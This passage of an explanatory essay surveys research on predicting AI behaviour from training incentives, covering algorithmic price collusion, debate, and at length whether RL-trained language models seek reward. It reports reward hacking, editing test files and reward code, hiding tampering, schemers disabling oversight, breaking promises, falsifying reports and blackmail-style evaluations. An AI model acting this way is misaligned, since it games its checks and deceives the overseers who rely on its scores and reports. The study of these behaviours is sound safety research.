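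They then ran 1,000 simulations. About 41% ended with both firms using the last of these policies, 3.6% with both always charging the low price, and 2.4% with both using permanent punishment. The other 53% did not end in any of the three equilibria, though prices in those simulations may still have been high.

This is strong evidence that high prices alone do not show a collusive equilibrium. But the 53% is not directly comparable with the result from the larger market. Den Boer and colleagues required a best response after every possible pair of past prices, while Calvano and colleagues' figure of one half covers only the prices the programs went on charging. A pair of programs could pass Calvano and colleagues' test and fail den Boer and colleagues' because of how they would react to prices that never occur.

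den Boer and colleagues also object to the undercutting test, because policies that are not collusive can produce the same pattern of falling and recovering prices. The calculation of best responses is better evidence, since it does not depend on how anyone interprets a price pattern.

The learning settings affect which equilibria are possible and how often the programs reach a collusive one. While both programs explore a lot, only the low-price equilibrium exists, because a rival that often picks prices at random cannot reliably reward or punish. In the two-price simulations, the policy that most often sustained high prices became an equilibrium only after 12,308 periods, when exploration fell below about 29%. In one set of runs, 46% ended in a collusive equilibrium, compared with 1% when exploration declined 100 times faster and 55% when it declined 100 times more slowly.

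These figures count against the simplest version of the incomplete-learning explanation, since more exploration led to more collusive equilibria. But the type of learning can matter more than the amount. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which programs that also learned from what other prices would have earned ended up with competitive prices. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* studies firms that take turns setting prices. Q-learning programs could reach collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices, but with more prices they increasingly ended in price cycles that stayed above the competitive level.

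Whether real firms would use these programs is a separate question. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to matter for a firm's profits. It adds that the firms would have to start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, which itself suggests an explicit agreement. These are good reasons to doubt that Q-learning is a danger in real markets, but they do not affect what the simulations show about learning.

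The prediction that the programs would charge the Bertrand–Nash price failed. It used the equilibrium of a single round, although the programs played many rounds and could remember the previous one. Predicting "some equilibrium of the repeated game" would have been more accurate, but many individual runs did not reach one. Such equilibria also include both low and high prices, so that prediction gives little information about what customers will pay. A useful forecast has to include the learning rule and how exploration declines, because these determine which equilibrium the programs reach, if any.

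### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without first being trained in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period, each model saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a language model.

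The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the Bertrand–Nash level, but prices were much higher with the first prompt, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. The firms' economic incentives were identical under both prompts, so no one could have predicted the difference from those incentives alone.

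To look for causes of the models' pricing, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of each run, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. The new prices were substantially higher, so a written concern about price wars can raise prices, but the experiment does not show how often it did so in the original runs. Of 88,419 sentences in the models' plans, only 239 contained the phrase "price war" or "pricing war", although others may have expressed the same idea in different words.

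The models also tended to follow a competitor's price cuts and increases, and this effect faded over several periods, which is consistent with a strategy of reward and punishment. The evidence for an equilibrium is weaker than for Q-learning, because nobody can list what a language model would do after every possible history and calculate the best response. Some runs even ended with prices above the monopoly level. Two firms that had fully solved the problem would have no reason to charge such prices, because they reduce the firms' joint profit.

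GPT-4 is an old model, and the main data are from December 2023 and January 2024, but Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found similar behaviour in a market with several products, where firms choose how much to sell instead of what to charge. The language models divided the market between them.

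GPT-4 was trained to predict text and satisfy users, not to earn profits in this market, so these experiments test only part of the inference from training signal to behaviour. The prediction of competitive prices assumes that a model told to maximise profit will act as if it had been trained to. The results are evidence against using the single-round equilibrium as a forecast, but they can't show whether training on profits would lead to that equilibrium.

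### Debate between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

In a simple debate game, whether honesty is the equilibrium depends on how often an honest debater beats a dishonest one. Each debater chooses whether to argue for the truth or for a falsehood. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Otherwise the honest debater wins with probability h. If h is 0.6, an honest debater wins 50% of debates against an honest opponent and 60% against a liar, while a liar wins 40% and 50%. Honesty is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. If h is 0.4, by the same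 reasoning, the only equilibrium is for both to lie.

The equilibrium therefore depends on the judge as well as the rules of the debate. Practice may make debaters better at exposing lies or at telling them. The equilibrium can therefore change during training, so researchers have to measure how h changes as the debaters improve.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did this with difficult questions about short stories. The debaters argued for competing answers, so the judge's accuracy was the share of debates won by the debater with the right answer, which is h in the small game. The researchers trained the debaters with DPO on debates between copies of the same model. The estimated win rate against other versions from the same training process rose from 31% for the starting model to 67% for the fully trained one. The judge also became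 more accurate.

For comparison, the researchers trained consultants, which argue for an answer without an opponent. The judge agreed with the untrained consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one 50% of the time. Training made the consultant more persuasive, but these rates are a poor measure of the judge's accuracy. If consultants defend the right answer half the time, a perfect judge and a judge who guessed at random would both agree with them 50% of the time.

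The debate result supports the assumption that makes honesty the equilibrium, at least for one kind of question and with 2024 models. The experiment assigned debaters their sides, so it does not test whether training would lead them to choose honesty. A fall in accuracy would have counted only against the claim that honesty is the equilibrium.

The win rates also don't show that the final debater was close to equilibrium, because they compare it with other versions of itself, and KataGo did well by that standard too. A stricter test would be to freeze the trained debater and train a new opponent to defend wrong answers against it. If the new opponent often persuaded the judge, the debater would have a weakness that self-play had not exposed.

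## Whether large language models trained by reinforcement learning seek reward

A language model that wins debates may be trying to win, or it may only be repeating moves that won in training. We can't determine which from its win rate, because both lead to the same moves as long as the judge stays the same. We face the same uncertainty with any model that exploits a flawed reward. To predict what such a model will do in a new situation, we need to know whether it is pursuing reward or something that coincided with reward in training.

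### The argument that reward is not the target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reinforcement learning will not normally produce a reward optimiser, a system that reliably chooses reward over the task when the two conflict. The argument has four premises:

1. Reward is an event in training that makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.
2. Early in training, the thoughts that lead to reward are about the task. A robot that earns reward for binning rubbish is detecting rubbish and steering its arm, not thinking about reward.
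3. Training therefore builds motives about the task first.
4. By the time the robot understands that it could press its own reward button, it has a reason not to. Pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing, and the robot would then bin less rubbish.

Turner concluded that reward would not be a trained system's main goal, though it might be a weaker, secondary one.

The second premise needs the most defence, because a thought about reward could also precede a rewarded action. Turner replied that if the robot works in a blue room, a thought about blue walls could precede the action too, and nobody expects the robot to become obsessed with blue walls. But a thought about blue walls is relevant in only one room, whereas a system trained on a thousand kinds of task could use the thought "what would score well here?" in all of them. Turner granted that broad training might strengthen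 reward-focused thinking, but added that such training selects just as strongly for doing each task.

The fourth premise depends on how engineers set up the training. If the robot bumps into the button while exploring, the reward will reinforce pressing it. Turner proposed keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect of pressing it. But language models that learn to code often have access from the start to the files that test their work.

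### Learned algorithms that pursue reward

Critics of the essay objected that a simple training rule can produce a policy that itself pursues reward. Suppose one lever gives a reward 80% of the time and another 20%, and the levers have a 1% chance of swapping each round. A network that receives no input can only learn to favour one lever, and will keep pulling it after a swap. A network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch, because switching at the right time brings more reward.

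After a long run of payouts, the best policy is to switch levers after three failures in a row, when the probability that the levers have swapped reaches about 51%. A network that has learned this policy follows the reward to the other lever even though its parameters no longer change. Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on slot machines and found that they matched the optimal player, which shows that ordinary training can produce policies of this kind.

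This refutes any general inference from "the training rule only strengthens actions" to "the trained system does not pursue reward", but it doesn't show that language models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense. In the lever game, the only task is to collect reward, so the player never has to choose between reward and the task. The player also sees its rewards during play, whereas a language model's score normally goes to the training procedure, not into the model's input.

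### Turner's reassessment

In December 2025, Turner responded to the many people who had asked whether frequent reward hacking in language models proved the essay wrong. He said that "reward hacking" covers two things. Specification gaming is scoring well through an unintended solution, such as code that returns the expected answer to each test without solving the problem. Reward optimisation is raising the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Turner considers almost all observed reward hacking to be specification gaming, which the essay did not rule out.

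The line between specification gaming and reward optimisation is not always clear. One commenter described a model that had to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. That could be a fake solution to the task or an attack on the measurement. Another commenter called it specification gaming, because the timer only supplies an input to the reward function, as a camera might. On that view, editing a test file may be specification gaming too, and few models would ever have the chance to do what counts as reward optimisation.

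Turner withdrew one argument, that a system will not be thinking about reward early in training. Language models are trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He gave two other reasons for taking reward optimisation more seriously than he did in 2022. Models may imitate the many texts in which clever AI systems seek reward, and it now looks fairly easy to instruct or train a model to prioritise reward.

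Turner supports the essay's main claim with *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits and then gave it access to its own reward code. Turner writes that the model changed the code in 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic reports that it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide the change in 7 of those 45. A model not trained on these tasks made no changes in 100,000 trials.

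The corrected rate is about 0.14%, so this model was far from reliably choosing reward. But training on milder exploits seems to have made tampering more likely, even though the series never rewarded it. The model is far weaker than current ones.

#### Two predictions

Turner still predicts that standard training will not produce a reward optimiser, and has stated what would prove this wrong. There would have to be a published result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning meets three conditions:

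- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

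The second prediction is that even if such a result appears, reinforcement learning alone will not be the cause. To refute this, researchers would have to meet the three conditions and do at least one of the following: repeat the result in a model that had read nothing about AI, show that the result persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AI are removed, or trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning with a credible analysis.

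The third condition is stricter than the essay's definition of a reward optimiser. A model that always did what the grader would score highly, at the expense of the task, would fit the definition without interfering with the reward signal. Finding such a model could disprove the essay's original claim without disproving Turner's prediction.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to predict which motives training will produce. It applies to any "cognitive pattern", meaning a way of thinking that could drive a system's actions. The reasoning goes as follows:

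1. List the candidate patterns.
2. Work out what each would make the system do in training.
3. Trace the consequences of those actions, such as passing a test, getting a high score and so having training strengthen the pattern.
4. Expect the patterns that do most to gain influence over the deployed system to be the likeliest to have it.

Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it such as influence in deployment, for its own sake. Schemers score well to gain power later. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that happened to score well, such as tendencies to flatter users and to write the expected test results into the code.

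Under the model, patterns that earn less reward lose influence, but patterns that earn equal reward keep the same influence relative to each other. Suppose 10% of coding tasks have faulty tests that can be passed only by cheating. A pattern that never cheats passes 90% of tasks, while a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a well-tuned kludge all pass 100%. If each pattern's influence grows in proportion to its pass rate, then after 50 rounds the influence of each cheating pattern relative to the honest one will have grown by a factor of (1/0.9)^50, or about 194. If the three cheating patterns started with influence in the ratio 1 : 2 : 7, that ratio will be unchanged.

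Selection therefore works against patterns that miss reward that others get, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining patterns produces a given system's behavior. That depends on how common each pattern was at the start and how easily training can produce it. Finding that a model cheats is not evidence for one of the three over the others.

In deployment, a schemer might disable oversight when it gets the chance, and a capable fitness-seeker would look for new ways to get a high score. A kludge whose habits suited the training tasks would be unlikely to carry out an unfamiliar plan competently.

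According to a later clarification, the model leaves out an AI system's reflection on what it wants, which may turn out to be the main cause of the system's motives. The model also leaves out many concrete ways particular motives could arise. Both culture and natural selection have strongly shaped human motives, and the clarification predicts something similar for AI systems once they are coherent enough over long periods. Their motives could then keep changing during deployment, as copies communicate and build up memories.

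### The same reward with a different explanation

If the model is right, engineers could change which motives survive training without changing the reward. For example, if they tell the system during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks, a pattern that follows instructions will also cheat and pass 100% of the tasks, so training no longer selects against it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, published in November 2025. Models that learned to exploit coding tasks also began to fake good behaviour, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described the exploits as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still learned the exploits but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

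This is a serious problem for any prediction based on the reward alone. The reward and the exploit that earned it were the same in both cases, but the models behaved differently elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. They then scored each trained model's misbehaviour on ten measures. One gave the model a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, and another let it frame a colleague for a compliance violation.

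Models that learned to cheat without the inoculating prompt became more misaligned, while those that learned with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The method may not work in every setting, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested in an outside replication.

Jose and Stastny mainly asked whether a belief implanted beforehand would have the same effect as the prompt. They used other language models to generate about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in training environments. They fine-tuned Llama on these documents and then trained it on the exploitable problems. Before the second step, the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating.

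It nevertheless became more misaligned than the models without the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so if the documents had no effect, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores less than 1% of the time.

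The documents did affect later behaviour when they created a new association instead of contradicting an old one. In a control experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the models that learned to cheat then expressed those views. So a model's stated opinion of reward hacking can be a poor predictor of what the model will learn from being rewarded for it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

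A model that tries to help the user behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy the grader whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished these aims by changing what models believed the grader rewards. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

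One experiment measured reward-seeking by fine-tuning two copies of a model and comparing how often each used a given coding style. The first copy was trained on documents in which the grader prefers one style and users prefer another, and the second on documents with the preferences reversed. Suppose the first copy reads that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) and users don't, and uses them 80% of the time. The second reads the reverse and uses them 30% of the time. The measure of reward-seeking is then the gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

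Reversing both preferences together was important because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's preference and models guessed the other's. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training had reduced the leaning.

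#### Results from a real training run

They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. The run trained only capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against EU law, the gap between them changed much less across checkpoints. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints are just better at absorbing documents.

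The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. It also comes from a single training run, so other runs may differ.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against completing the task. The model could finish a programming task only with a certain tool, but to get access to the tool it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise.

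| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

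Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so gpt-oss-120b had probably learned something more general than a habit of editing test files.

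This interpretation assumes that fine-tuning on documents changes a model's beliefs and little else, which the experiments by Jose and Stastny give some reason to doubt. Their documents failed when the content contradicted what the model had already learned. The results on coding style are fairly safe from this objection, because a grader's preference for certain quotation marks is a new fact that contradicts nothing the model has learned. The objection applies more to the documents about honesty, because a model may already associate its developer with wanting honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises substantially, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty was enough to make the model more honest.

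#### Whether anything has refuted Turner

No published result appears to have met Turner's three conditions yet. The o3 experiment comes fairly close, but its 87% figure is the wrong one to compare with the 70% threshold, because in that case the model believed the grader rewarded completing the task, so seeking reward and doing the task called for the same behavior.

The other late result is more relevant. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done, the late checkpoint avoided the forbidden tool 91% of the time, leaving the task unfinished. That looks like choosing reward over task completion, but an honest model would also keep its promise, and the early checkpoint did so 76% of the time.

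In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, well below 70%. One test asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A model that answers with an even number fails the task to get reward, but it does not interfere with the reward signal, so that answer cannot satisfy Turner's third condition. The models that edited test files come closer, if test files count as part of the reward signal, but nobody has reported giving them the clear choice that the first condition requires.

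The evidence so far therefore supports Turner's view of tampering, but counts against the broader hope that reinforcement learning would leave models indifferent to their graders. Turner predicted in 2022 that interest in reward would be secondary, but in the late o3 checkpoint, on these tasks, beliefs about the grader outweighed beliefs about what the developer wanted.

### How models respond to incentives in their surroundings

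Researchers can also learn about a model's motives by changing its circumstances without changing its training. For example, a model that deletes a message recommending its replacement might be trying to preserve itself. To test this, a researcher can remove the threat, keep everything else the same and see whether the model still deletes the message. This comparison is more informative than the deletion alone, because a researcher who tries enough prompts can get a model to do almost anything.

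The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) applied this idea on a large scale. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 factors in 11 simulated workplaces and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 language models. They called six factors strategic because these affect whether misbehaviour would serve a goal. These included a conflict between the model's goal and the humans', a threat to replace the model, and human review of its actions. The other six included the date, irrelevant text and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

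The study estimated how much each factor multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that break norms or go against what the humans intended. UK AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, reports that a goal conflict multiplies the odds by roughly 1.5. This would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, or a rate of 50% to 60%.

Strategic factors explained about half of the changes in behaviour, and between 30% and 70% for many individual models. More capable models were not more strategic overall, although some evidence suggested that they responded more to goal conflicts. The one-half figure depends on which 12 factors the researchers chose, as UK AISI acknowledges, so the effects of individual factors are more informative.

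Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This avoided a mistake that is easy to make when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. Any change would probably have lowered the rate, because they had tuned the scenario to produce misbehaviour in that exact form.

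Instructions mattered as much as incentives in these results, which fits poorly with the view that the models only calculate what would serve their goals. Misbehaviour also increased when it served a goal, which is hard to explain as pure confusion. But a goal conflict could raise the rate of misbehaviour because the model has goals of its own, or because the conflict draws attention to the chance to misbehave. The study's design doesn't separate these explanations, and none of its factors changed what the models believed about their training reward.

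#### Stated and binding incentives

Developers often tell a model in its prompt that someone will grade its work. If models generally sought high scores, we would expect such statements to change their behaviour. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) measured how six models' manipulative behaviour changed with incentives across 13,590 scenarios. Binding incentives changed the payoffs, while others only restated or emphasised a goal the model already had. A larger slope in the table means behaviour changed more as the incentive grew.

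| Environment | Kind of incentive | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tokens | Binding | 0.250 |
| Rating candidates on a committee | Binding | 0.181 |
| Sorting a user's email | Stated | 0.079 |
| Contributing to a common pool | Stated | 0.054 |
| Debating a factual claim | Stated | 0.014 |
| Selling a product | Stated | 0.010 |

In the bargaining game, two models each declared how much they valued 100 tokens and received shares in proportion. If both value the tokens at 10 and say so, each gets 50, but if one claims 30 instead, it gets 75. The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for overstating. At 250, a model could not gain by lying, and the five reasoning models almost stopped doing it. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that does not reason before answering, lied about as often as before.

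Zaman and colleagues conclude that models do not respond to incentives that are merely stated. Their claim is stronger because they predicted the low average for the email task before running it. But each environment had only one kind of incentive, so the difference could come from the environments. The researchers also caution that slopes from different tasks are not directly comparable, yet their conclusion depends on comparing them. Responses to the email task also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had slopes of 0.203 and 0.187, slightly above the average for the binding incentive on the committee, while the other four models hardly responded.

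Another reason the experiment is weak evidence about reward-seeking is that a model may have learned in training what its graders check, and so pay little attention to a sentence about performance in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of prompts partly because a model may disbelieve a preference stated in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

### Why a model's reasoning does not settle the matter

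Language models' written reasoning sometimes mentions graders. In one o3 transcript, the model considers whether the grader would pass an honest admission of failure, concludes that it would not, and then breaks a promise it had made. Such text may not reveal the model's actual motive, even though it reads like a confession.

Turner lists several explanations, besides wanting reward for its own sake, for why a model might write "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts in which AI systems talk about reward, or seeking reward as a means to something else, as a schemer would. A model is the kind of system Turner argued against only if it wants reward for its own sake. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that agents that had attacked an outside company during a test seemed mainly interested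 in how the test's scorer worked. That conclusion leaves the same uncertainty about whether the agents wanted reward for its own sake.

A model can also take its grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than finding the representation, because it shows that the model was using the representation. It doesn't show whether the model was seeking reward or using information about the grader for some other purpose.

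### Interventions that would separate the motives

Consider a model that passes its coding tests by writing the expected answers into the program. Here is what each motive would predict if experimenters made either of two changes, assuming that the model believes what they tell it:

| Motive | The tests no longer affect the score | The score counts, but training will not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for its own sake | Works on whatever now affects the score | Still pursues a high score |
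| Power later | Works on whatever now affects the score | Has less reason to care about the score |
| A habit of passing tests | Goes on writing in the answers | Goes on writing in the answers |
| Doing what it thinks the user wants | Follows the user's wishes | Follows the user's wishes |

The first change distinguishes a fixed habit from behavior aimed at the score. Højmark and colleagues made a similar change to what the grader preferred, and the late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior to match, which a fixed habit would not explain.

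The second change is needed to separate a model that values reward from a schemer. The definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use covers both, so their results can't distinguish the two. The prediction for the schemer also depends on what it thinks is at stake, because it would still want a high score if it thought a low one might lead developers to retrain or replace it.

Experimenters could test whether a model is a reward optimiser in Turner's strict sense or merely follows its grader's preferences by giving it a way to change its score directly without doing the task. They would have to use many kinds of task and a model that had not already earned reward for tampering.

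All these tests become harder as models get better at recognising them. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users over the grader because it thought the real graders would reward this. An obedient model would have given the same answer, so only the model's reasoning revealed its motive. Højmark and colleagues warn that future models may also notice that someone has altered their beliefs, and then suppress the behaviour the test is meant to reveal.
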